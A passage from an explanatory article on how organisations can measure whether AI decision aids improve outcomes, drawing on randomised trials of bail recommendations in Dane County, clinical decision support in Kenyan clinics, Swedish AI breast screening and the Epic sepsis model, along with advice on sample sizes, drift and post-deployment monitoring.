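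Helzner instead proposes stating a standard for good decisions and checking whether people or systems follow it. One standard is to weigh each possible consequence by its probability and choose the option with the best expected result. Under this standard, a nurse may be right to act on an alert that is probably false. Without waiting to see which patients die, an auditor can look for nurses who check patients with a 30% risk and skip others with a 50% risk.

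However, a sensible procedure doesn't guarantee good results. The college counsellors interviewed students at length and still predicted grades no better than a simple equation. Outcomes are much more informative over many cases. When the nurse ignores an alert, the patient may be fine seven times in ten, but if she ignored 1,350 alerts, she would leave 400 deteriorating patients without help. A hospital therefore needs to examine how people made individual decisions and judge its overall policy by outcomes.

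### Groups hidden by an average

Suppose deaths at the hospital fall from 100 to 80 after it introduces the alerts. Deaths fall from 85 to 55 on the medical wards but rise from 15 to 25 on the surgical wards. Measuring only total deaths would show the improvement but miss the increase among surgical patients.

The kidney alerts may be a real example of this. According to *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, an article for children's kidney specialists, the first randomised trial compared alerts for 1,201 patients with usual care for 1,192. After seven days, the groups didn't differ on a combined measure of kidney function, dialysis and death. A later analysis suggested that some patients might benefit, including women and older people. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* adds that alerts led to more dialysis on that trial's surgical wards, and that a second trial in 2021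 found higher death rates with alerts in non-teaching hospitals.

Such findings need caution, because anyone who examines enough groups will find differences by chance. If the alerts had no effect on anybody and the hospital tested 20 separate groups at the usual 5% threshold, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false finding. It should therefore choose in advance a few groups where it has reason to expect a difference. Real differences can also go undetected when groups are small. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, a study of suicide prediction, found no difference in its model's performance between demographic groups, but its estimates for some groups were too imprecise to rule one out.

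### How to choose

The hospital can start by asking patients and their families what matters to them. They may care about pain, or about whether they can go home afterwards, neither of which appears in a count of deaths. Researchers often skip this step. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a review of trials in heart medicine, found that none of them used outcomes reported by patients.

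The hospital should then name the harm it expects as well as the benefit. In suicide prevention, a false alarm can lead to a visit from the police or a stay in a psychiatric ward against the patient's will, so a count of suicides would leave out much of the damage. The hospital's false alerts could cause unnecessary transfers to intensive care and take nurses away from patients without an alert, so it should record how those patients fare too.

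The hospital also has to decide when to measure before it sees any results, since otherwise it could pick whichever date looks best. A short period is convenient but may miss important outcomes. *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, notes that data on cancers that appear between screening appointments can take years to collect. If the hospital counts survival from the alert, software that gives 11 hours' warning instead of 1 will seem to extend a dying patient's life by 10 hours, even if he dies at the same time. Counting from admission avoids this error.

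An organisation should also record whose results it doesn't know. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and a court doesn't learn whether a defendant it detained would have turned up for trial. Lebovitz and colleagues point out that when a patient doesn't come back, a clinic may assume its diagnosis was right, although the patient may have got worse and gone elsewhere. If a hospital measures deaths within 30 days and can't trace 300 of its 10,000 patients, those 300 could easily include 20 deaths, enough to cancel out an apparent fall from 100 to 80. The hospital should publish the number of patients it couldn't trace next to the number who died.

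## Finding out whether the AI made decisions better

A hospital can trace every patient and count every death correctly and still not know how many lives its software saved, because most of the survivors would have lived anyway. The effect of an AI on a person is the difference between what happens to that person when the decision-maker has the AI and what happens when she doesn't. Each person experiences only one of the two, so nobody observes what would have happened to the same person under a different decision, which statisticians call a counterfactual outcome.

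Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 978 will survive with or without the alerts and 14 will die either way. Another 6 will survive only if the nurse gets the alerts, and 2 will die only if she gets them, because a false alert calls her away at the wrong moment. So 20 patients die without the alerts and 16 die with them, an average effect of 4 fewer deaths per 1,000.

Researchers can estimate that average by switching the alerts on for a random half of a large group of patients. Random halves contain roughly the same mix of people, so the deaths in the half without alerts show roughly how many people in the other half would have died without them. But researchers can't identify which patients the alerts saved, or tell whether the alerts saved 6 people and killed 2 or saved 4 and killed nobody.

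People who use an AI often make claims about what would have happened without it. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy brought to a clinic in Nairobi with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer who saw him, thought he had a cold. A prompt from an AI tool led her to listen to his heart, and she heard a sign of a defect that a specialist later confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she says. She is probably right, since she already thought he had a cold when the prompt appeared. But stories like this can't establish the tool's average effect, because a clinician remembers a prompt that revealed a heart defect and has no way to notice a patient who did worse because a prompt distracted her.

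Researchers can sometimes observe the decisions made with and without AI for the same person, though never the outcomes of both. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, asked health workers at two Nigerian clinics to draft a care plan for each patient, then let them revise it after reading an LLM's feedback. Physicians at the clinics, who examined and treated the same patients, assessed the plans without knowing which ones the LLM had influenced. Because both plans were for the same patient, differences between patients don't affect the comparison. However, a health worker who expects feedback may write a more careless first draft, which would make the LLM look more useful than it is.

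### Selective labels

When a court detains a defendant or a bank refuses a loan, the decision determines which outcome anyone can record. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and police rearrest 100 of those released. If the court had released everyone, there would have been between 100 and 400 rearrests, depending on what the 300 detained defendants would have done. An analyst can't safely assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, because the judge may have acted on information missing from the data. If she detained a man because he threatened a witness in the courtroom, and nobody recorded the threat, he will look in the data just like someone she released. A risk score's accuracy figure has the same weakness if it is calculated only from released defendants, because it leaves out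 the people whom judges considered most dangerous.

### Randomising what the judge sees

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, offer a way round much of this problem. They developed it for hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person without a deposit or sets cash bail, an amount that the person must pay to go free. The method has four steps:

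1. Compute the AI's recommendation in every case.
2. Choose at random whether the judge sees it.
3. Let the judge decide every case.
4. Record her decision and whether police arrest the person again.

The experiment randomizes only what information the judge has, and the judge still decides who goes to jail. A court can therefore run it even where the law requires a person to decide.

The method needs a few assumptions. Cases must be assigned to groups at random, and each must have some chance of falling into either group. Without randomisation, researchers would have to assume that the recorded facts account for every relevant difference between the groups. Showing the recommendation must affect the defendant only through the judge's decision. That assumption would fail if the judge told him that a computer had rated him dangerous and he behaved differently as a result. A recommendation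 in one case must also not affect the judge's decisions in others, as it might if she gradually learned how the tool scores people. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this assumption more plausible. The method doesn't require them to assume that the data contain all of the judge's reasons.

A judge can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a person whom she releases without bail and who is then arrested for a new crime. A false positive is a person for whom she sets bail although he would have stayed out of trouble if released without it. The overall measure adds the two:

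risk = share of false negatives + w × share of false positives

Here w is how bad an unnecessary bail is compared with a missed offence. If w is 1, both errors count equally and the risk is the share of wrong decisions.

The court can count false negatives but not false positives, because it never sees what people required to post bail would have done without bail. It can still work out whether the AI raised or lowered the number of false positives by comparing, say, 1,000 cases the judge decides alone with 1,000 the judge decides with the AI.

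| | Judge alone | Judge with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, not rearrested | 600 | 630 | +30 |
| Released without bail, rearrested | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 | −20 |

Random assignment gave the two groups about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. With the AI, the judge released 30 more of these people and set bail for 30 fewer, so false positives fell by 30. Nobody knows whether they fell from 200 to 170 or from 100 to 70. False negatives fell by 10, so the AI prevented 40 errors per 1,000 cases.

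Comparing the judge with an AI that decides alone is harder, because no one in the experiment received a decision made by the AI alone. The court can only calculate a range. Suppose that in the 1,000 cases the judge decided alone, the AI would have set bail for 200 people whom she released. If police later rearrested 30 of them but not the other 170, the AI would have avoided 30 errors and made 170 new ones, a net increase of 140.

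The AI would also have released 50 people for whom the judge set bail. If all 50 would have committed crimes, releasing them adds 50 errors, and if none would have, it removes 50. The AI alone would therefore make between 90 and 190 more errors than the judge, so the court knows that the AI is worse, though not by exactly how much. If there had been 200 such people, the range would have run from 60 fewer errors to 340 more, and the court couldn't have told which was better. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by combining information from both groups. The court can also use the same records to assess an AI it has never used, provided someone can compute what that AI would have recommended.

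### The bail study

The tool in Dane County was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores a person's risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. It uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests. In 25% of these cases, the person was later arrested for a new crime.

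When the judge didn't see the recommendation, she disagreed with it in just over 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the tool changed some decisions. But it didn't significantly change the share of wrong decisions, overall or among male, female, white or non-white defendants.

The PSA alone would have set bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. If an unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed offence, the judge is clearly preferable. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better, and the PSA was not clearly preferable at any relative weight the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. Llama 3, an older open-source LLM given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge. The PSA's extra errors may come from a strict cut-off for bail, which officials set, rather than from poor predictions, so these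 results may not conflict with the evidence that formulas usually predict better than people.

The researchers also looked for the cases in which the judge should see the recommendation. The best rule they found was to show it only for people who had relatively high scores for both missing court and committing a new crime, along with a warning for violence. Even this rule lowered the share of wrong decisions by only about 1 percentage point.

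These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method. The method judges every decision by what the person would do if released without bail. If a man would commit a crime whether or not he had to pay, setting bail counts as correct, even though it wouldn't prevent the crime. The method also uses arrests as a proxy for crimes.

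### A prediction tool as a change of policy

A court that adopts a risk score changes what judges know, what they have to justify and how staff spend their time. Liu and colleagues argue that a deployed prediction tool is therefore a policy intervention, and that organisations should evaluate it like any other new policy, by its effect on people's outcomes.

Evaluating a policy requires a realistic alternative to compare it with. Liu and colleagues use Johnson and Zhang's (2022) term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a model, which is often to follow simple rules about who has priority. A hospital without alert software would still have nurses and charts, and it might have spent the money on two more nurses. If those nurses would have saved more lives than the software, buying the software was a mistake even if it works. Using such tools also takes more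 than money. The VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that many US cities have used to decide which homeless people get housing first, requires an hour-long interview with many sensitive questions.

Treating a prediction as an intervention can also change whom an organisation should help. Suppose a hospital has one free specialist nurse and two patients. One has an 80% risk of dying, or 78% with the nurse's help, and the other has a 30% risk, or 15% with her help. A model that ranks patients by risk sends her to the first patient, but she would do far more good with the second. Liu and colleagues write the two rules as follows, where Y(0) is the outcome without help, Y(1) the outcome with it, and t a cut-off:

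by risk: help if E[Y(0) | X] > t

by benefit: help if E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] > t

In the second rule, a higher Y has to mean a better outcome. They accept that an organisation may choose to help the neediest even if others would benefit more, but want it to do so openly. Estimating benefit is also harder than estimating risk, because it requires good evidence about similar people who did and didn't get help.

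Evaluating a tool as a policy makes it harder to tell what the prediction itself contributed. New Jersey introduced algorithmic risk assessment for defendants in 2017, and Liu and colleagues cite a 67% fall in pretrial detention since then. They also warn that such successes are hard to separate from wider reforms made at the same time. This may not matter to a government deciding only whether to keep the whole package, but it should matter a great deal to another state that wants to buy only the software, which might have done little by itself.

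### An AI consultant in Kenyan clinics

The tool that prompted Njeri to check the baby's heart is AI Consult. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built it on GPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI. It reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green mark if it detects no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it.

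Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, randomly gave about half of the clinicians at 15 clinics access to a tool called AI Consult and compared nearly 40,000 visits. Independent physicians who didn't know about the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, so one fewer visit in every 14 had a treatment error.

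Patients' own reports showed much less. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data, and the study was too small to detect such a difference reliably. Some other outcomes were misleading. For example, patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere after receiving inappropriate medicines (7.9%) than after receiving only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted. A clinic that measured only return visits might have rewarded bad prescribing.

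Some of the improvement in the error figures may come from better notes rather than better care, because the physicians could judge only what the clinicians had written, and the AI group wrote longer notes. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Visits in the AI group also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0.

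The results depended on more than the software. In the first month, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which was not significant. Penda then coached its staff and showed each clinician how their response to red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The 13% fall came in the weeks that followed. This supports Liu and colleagues' argument, since a clinic that installed the same software without the coaching might get a much smaller benefit.

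*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at Penda that was designed to measure what happened to patients. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and telephoned them 3 and 14 days after their visit. The main outcome was "treatment failure", which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

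After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups had a different mix of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and under 9% of those in the other group, while another, Pipeline, supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the other. An invented example shows how this can reverse a result.

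| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

Patients do better with the AI in each clinic but worse overall, because most of the AI patients attend the clinic where failures are common. Adjusting for the clinic is therefore reasonable, but Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures without mentioning that the AI group had slightly more failures before adjustment. The trial's results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, so a large benefit is unlikely and a small one is possible.

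As in the earlier study, the clinicians' work improved. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate if the clinician had used the AI. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians thought the clinician's response was justified in 28%. Patients might therefore benefit more if clinicians made better use of good advice, but the trial can't show this. The LLM cost about 4 US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, so even a small health benefit could be good value.

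### AI in Swedish breast screening

The MASAI trial studied a case with more steps between prediction and outcome. In ordinary Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, and Lund University notes that such radiologists are in short supply. In the trial, an AI scored each mammogram to decide whether one or two radiologists should read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result for 105,934 women, whom the researchers randomly assigned to screening with AI or to the usual two readers.

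That result was the rate of interval cancers, cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers aimed to show that screening with AI was not much worse, because the AI let one radiologist do the work of two in many cases. They had decided in advance to tolerate a rate up to 20% higher. The confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 18%, so the AI met that standard, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

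Screening itself found more cancers with AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and a 44% fall in radiologists' reading workload. Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

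The extra detections are good news only if those cancers would have caused harm. Adding detected and interval cancers gives about 8.0 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without. Random groups should have about the same number of cancers, so roughly 1.2 per 1,000 women in the usual-care group probably had a similar cancer that nobody had yet found. Some of those cancers will appear later and be harder to treat. Others may never cause harm, and finding cancers like these in the AI group led to needless treatment. The expert panel considers the benefit genuine because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but the panel is inferring the benefit from the kind of tumour, and the trial's main result doesn't include deaths.

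For a health service short of radiologists, the trial is good evidence for using the AI even without proof of fewer interval cancers, because screening with the AI did about as well with much less work. The same argument doesn't apply to the Kenyan clinics, where the AI was an addition to the clinician's work and its use is justified only if it improves care.

### How many people a trial needs

Bad outcomes are often rare, which makes even large trials inconclusive. Suppose the hospital tests its alerts on 10,000 patients, with 5,000 in each group, and 100 die without the alerts (2.0%) and 80 with them (1.6%). The difference is 0.4 percentage points. Its standard error is

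√(0.020 × 0.980 ÷ 5,000 + 0.016 × 0.984 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 0.0027, or 0.27 points

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −0.1 to 0.9 points. The alerts may therefore prevent 9 deaths per 1,000 patients or cause 1. "No significant difference" would be a correct description of this result, but "the alerts don't save lives" would not.

The hospital should have calculated the necessary size in advance. Researchers usually want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. The approximate number of patients in each group is

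n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and the usual 5% significance level.

| Deaths without the AI | Deaths with the AI | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,300 |
| 2.0% | 1.6% | 17,300 |
| 2.0% | 1.8% | 73,100 |

With 5,000 patients in each group, the hospital had only about a one in three chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many patients, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

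A trial that randomises nurses or clinicians instead of patients needs even more people. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so 90 of them provide less information than 90 patients of different clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying their sample by 1.5. The same adjustment would raise the hospital's 17,300 to about 26,000. They planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was very optimistic for a tool that only gives advice. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told the reporters that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

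Few hospitals can run a trial that large alone. Several could pool their results, or a hospital could choose a more common outcome that still matters to patients, such as an emergency transfer to intensive care. It could also count clinicians' errors, as Korom and colleagues did. Counting errors requires far fewer visits, but it doesn't show whether fewer errors mean healthier patients.

### When randomising is impossible

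A hospital may be unable to randomise because its software works only for a whole building, or because managers have already installed it everywhere. The hospital then has to find another comparison.

A staggered rollout comes closest to a randomised trial. If the hospital plans to install the software on ten wards over ten months, it can draw the order by lot and each month compare the wards that have the software with those still waiting. A bad flu season then affects both groups. The comparison ends when the last ward gets the software, and early results may be unrepresentative if staff need time to learn, as they did at Penda. Nurses who move between wards may also take new habits with them, which makes the software's effect look smaller than it is.

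A before-and-after comparison is cheaper and much weaker. Suppose the death rate falls from 2.0% to 1.6% in the year after the hospital installs the software. The alerts may be responsible, but so may a mild winter, new staff or a change in which patients the hospital admits. Comparing the hospital with a similar one that doesn't have the software can help. If the second hospital's death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.8% over the same period, the software might account for only 0.1 points of the first hospital's 0.4-point drop. This assumes that both rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which nobody can verify. Liu and colleagues mention a sepsis warning system whose before-and-after results suggest fewer deaths. Such a result is a good reason to run a stronger study.

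A threshold comparison measures outcomes for patients just below and just above the cut-off for an alert. If the software sends an alert when a patient's risk reaches 30%, patients at 29% and 31% are almost equally ill, but only those at 31% trigger an alert. A jump in survival exactly at the cut-off would be convincing evidence that the alerts help. But the result applies only to patients near the cut-off and is little guide to whether alerts help someone with a 90% risk. The method also requires many patients within a narrow range, and it fails if something else changes at the same score, such as a rule that moves every patient above 30% to a better-staffed ward.

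Comparing nurses who choose to use an AI with those who don't is the least reliable option. The nurses who choose it may be more careful, more experienced or less busy, and statistical adjustment can remove only recorded differences. Studies without randomisation can still be right, though. According to the European expert panel, two of them found that AI-supported breast screening detected 17% and 18% more cancers, and the randomised trial found 29% more.

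### Whether it is right to withhold the AI

One objection to these trials is that some people go without a tool that might have saved them. Korom and colleagues describe a case that makes this objection hard to dismiss. AI Consult also ran silently for clinicians in the comparison group, so that researchers could see which alerts it would have given. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw one of these clinicians and later died. The software had generated several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them.

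The usual reply is that before a trial, nobody knows whether the tool helps. An infant in the AI group also died after red alerts, which the clinician may never have seen because the display was unreliable at that stage. In hindsight, it is much easier to find an alert that might have prevented a death than a patient who died because a clinician was dealing with a false alert in the next room. The later trial still could not establish whether patients were better off with the tool. People in the comparison group also received the same care they would have received if nobody had developed the tool.

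The reply is stronger when an organisation can't give the tool to everyone at once. If a hospital can train only half of its wards this year, some patients must wait anyway, and choosing the wards at random is at least as fair as starting with those whose managers push hardest. The reply is weaker when the tool is already running and someone has merely hidden its output. The hospital could then have a doctor watch the hidden alerts and step in when a patient is in immediate danger. This might save a life during the study, though it would also reduce the AI's measured benefit.

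Safeguards can limit the risk on both sides. In the later Kenyan trial, patients gave written consent, and an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 had enrolled and could recommend stopping the trial. The 2025 study relied on Penda's general consent form because the ethics committee considered the rollout part of normal care. A defendant has less choice than a patient because he can't take his case to another court. This is a good reason to randomise only what the judge sees and leave the decision to her.

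Installing an untested AI everywhere also puts people at risk, and it leaves no comparison group for detecting the harm. Once there is good evidence that a tool saves lives, however, a hospital can no longer justify withholding it just to measure its effect more precisely. The hospital can still compare two versions of the tool, or two ways of training nurses to use it, while giving every patient the best care it knows how to give.

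## Measuring results continuously after deployment

A trial may show that the hospital's alerts save lives, but the hospital has to keep measuring to know whether they still help. The trial covers only the patients, software and nurses of the months in which it ran. The EDPS warns against assuming that an automated system will keep operating in the conditions its designers expected. It gives the example of a self-driving car that depends on road markings, which may be damaged or missing.

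### Why an evaluation expires

Drift is any change that makes a system perform differently than it did in testing. The simplest kind is a change in the patients. If the hospital opens a unit for minor surgery, a smaller share of its patients will deteriorate and a smaller share of the system's alerts will be right, even though the software hasn't changed.

The data can drift too. A new laboratory analyser might give slightly higher readings for the same blood, and the software would treat them as signs of illness and send more alerts. In "concept drift", the same readings come to mean something different. If a new drug makes an infection easier to survive, fewer patients with a given fever and blood pressure will die, and a model trained on older records will overestimate their risk.

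Developers also release new versions, and users change their habits. Nurses may check less as they come to trust the alerts. Habits can improve too, as they did at the Kenyan clinics after Penda coached its staff, so an evaluation that ends too soon can undervalue a tool.

The Covid-19 pandemic caused unusually fast drift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model before and after each hospital's first Covid patient.

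| Week, counted from the first Covid case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Alerts as a share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Three weeks into the outbreak, nurses had 43% more alerts to answer than before the pandemic, with 35% fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and many of the extra alerts may have been right, though the study didn't measure accuracy. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off between three and four weeks after its first Covid patient, because nurses complained about the number. In the hospitals' pooled figures, the alert rate had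 stayed at 9% or 10% for two months and was clearly above that by the third week of the outbreak. A weekly chart of the rate might have prompted Michigan to switch the alerts off several days earlier, though its own rate may not have followed the average.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Three years later, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reported an outside test in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They applied the model to the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of these patients' 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed two thirds of the sepsis patients and had an area under the curve of 0.63. In just 183 of the 2,552 cases, it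 flagged a patient who had not received timely antibiotics, so it could have given doctors useful information in about one sepsis case in 14.

Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic trained the model on stays that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the start of each case from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told reporters the model was essentially trying to predict what physicians were already doing. He also said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, since the two teams had used different definitions. But a hospital buys a sepsis alert to find the patients its doctors have missed, and Epic's definition left those patients out.

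According to Tech Brew (2021), Epic replied that the researchers' scenario lacked the validation and tuning that organisations need to do before deployment. This is a fair criticism of the study, but it also means hospitals couldn't rely on Epic's figures without testing the model themselves.

The alerts may help patients even though the model predicts poorly. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Siwicki reports that a study by MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, and Case Western Reserve University found that the model's alerts led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes. The study randomised patients in an emergency department, where pharmacists as well as doctors received the alerts, so its result may not apply to an ordinary ward. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of various alert systems and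 found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced one, though some of that difference may come from other improvements the hospitals made at the same time.

In 2022 Epic released a second version. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* quotes the company as saying that it had adopted the current international definition of sepsis, which didn't exist when it built the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the cut-off at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

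| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Typical warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The new version did better than the old one everywhere. But the same software needed very different cut-offs, even though each health system had already tuned it on its own past patients. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60%. Even 60% overstates the model's performance, because the researchers left out patients whose sepsis began before a reliable score was available. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless the patient has had a certain blood test. At Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases, so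 the model caught about 42% of the total.

Results also depend on how predictions are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from June 2026, reports an area under the curve of 0.86 for the new version when it is evaluated once per hospital stay and 0.62 when every score is evaluated separately. When scores were evaluated separately, there were about 24 false alerts for each correct one. The model recalculates its score many times a day, so the second figure may be closer to what nurses experience.

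More than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the new version reduces deaths.

### A monitoring routine

The hospital can start measuring before launch by running its alert software silently for three months, recording alerts without showing them to nurses. About 2,500 patients will pass through the wards in that time and about 125 will deteriorate. This is enough to estimate the software's sensitivity to within about 7 percentage points, using outcomes that no alert has influenced. The hospital should also work out its usual rates of death and emergency transfer from a year or more of past records. It needs both sets of figures as a baseline to tell later whether anything has changed. This work takes some analysts' time, and for three months patients go without alerts that might have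 helped them.

Once the alerts are live, each one needs a log entry with the software's version and output, the nurse's decision and reason, and what later happened to the patient. If the log shows that nurses examined 90% of flagged patients in January and 60% in June, the hospital can ask why without waiting for deaths to rise. Recording the version lets analysts check whether results got worse on the day of an update. Software can fill in most of the log, though nurses have to type their reasons. Outcomes are the hardest to record because they arrive weeks later and are often stored in a different database. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists missing or delayed information about the right answer among the main barriers to monitoring.

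Next, the hospital could keep a small holdout group by hiding the alerts for a few randomly chosen patients. If a new drug lowers deaths throughout the hospital, it will also lower them in the holdout group, so the comparison still isolates the effect of the alerts. The holdout also provides predictions that nobody has acted on, so successful treatment can't make correct alerts look false. But a 5% holdout would contain only 500 patients a year, with about 68 hidden alerts and 10 deaths, and could detect only a very large change. And if the alerts prevent 4 deaths per 1,000 patients, hiding them for 500 patients would lead to about 2 more deaths a year.

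A permanent holdout therefore suits a benefits agency better than a hospital. If the agency uses software to choose which of 500,000 claims to check each year, a 1% holdout contains 5,000 claims, and the main drawback is that some wrong payments continue for longer.

Staff look at the cases a system flags, so errors among the others can go unnoticed for years. To find them, someone has to read a random sample of unflagged cases. Reading 300 patients' records at 15 minutes each takes 75 hours. About 1.2% of unflagged patients deteriorate, so the sample should contain three or four of them. If the software began to miss twice as many, the sample would contain about seven, which could easily happen by chance. A random audit of this size is a poor measure of how often the software misses patients. It is better at finding unfamiliar kinds of error, such as a group of patients whose readings never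 reach the software because their ward uses a different monitor. If a system acts without a reviewer, auditors also need to sample the cases it flags, since nobody else looks at those either.

Reports for separate groups, such as surgical patients or people over 80, can reveal harm that doesn't show up in an average. They take little work once the log exists, but small groups produce many false alarms. A ward that expects 2 deaths a quarter will have 4 or more in about one quarter in seven by chance, so the hospital should combine a year's figures for a ward of that size.

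Appeals and complaints can reveal errors that an agency's own records don't show, such as an income figure that belongs to somebody else. They also arrive quickly and are easy to count. But people appeal only if they know about the decision, understand it and have the energy to fight it, so a lack of appeals is weak evidence that decisions are right. The share of appeals that succeed is more informative. An agency that loses 40 of 50 appeals has a serious problem, even if those 50 are a tiny fraction of its cases.

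This information needs a named owner whose job is to read it and who can switch the system off. In workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, participants said it was often unclear what anyone was supposed to do after detecting an anomaly. The role costs part of a salary, and managers may resent the owner's power to stop a system they paid for.

She also needs limits that the hospital set in advance. For example, it might pause the alerts if their number stays 50% above the baseline for a week, and withdraw them if nobody can find and fix the cause within a month. Without such limits, managers who championed the software will usually find an explanation for each bad figure. A strict limit will sometimes make the hospital pause a system that is working well, so it should plan and practise what nurses will do during a pause, such as extra rounds.

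### Adding up small increases

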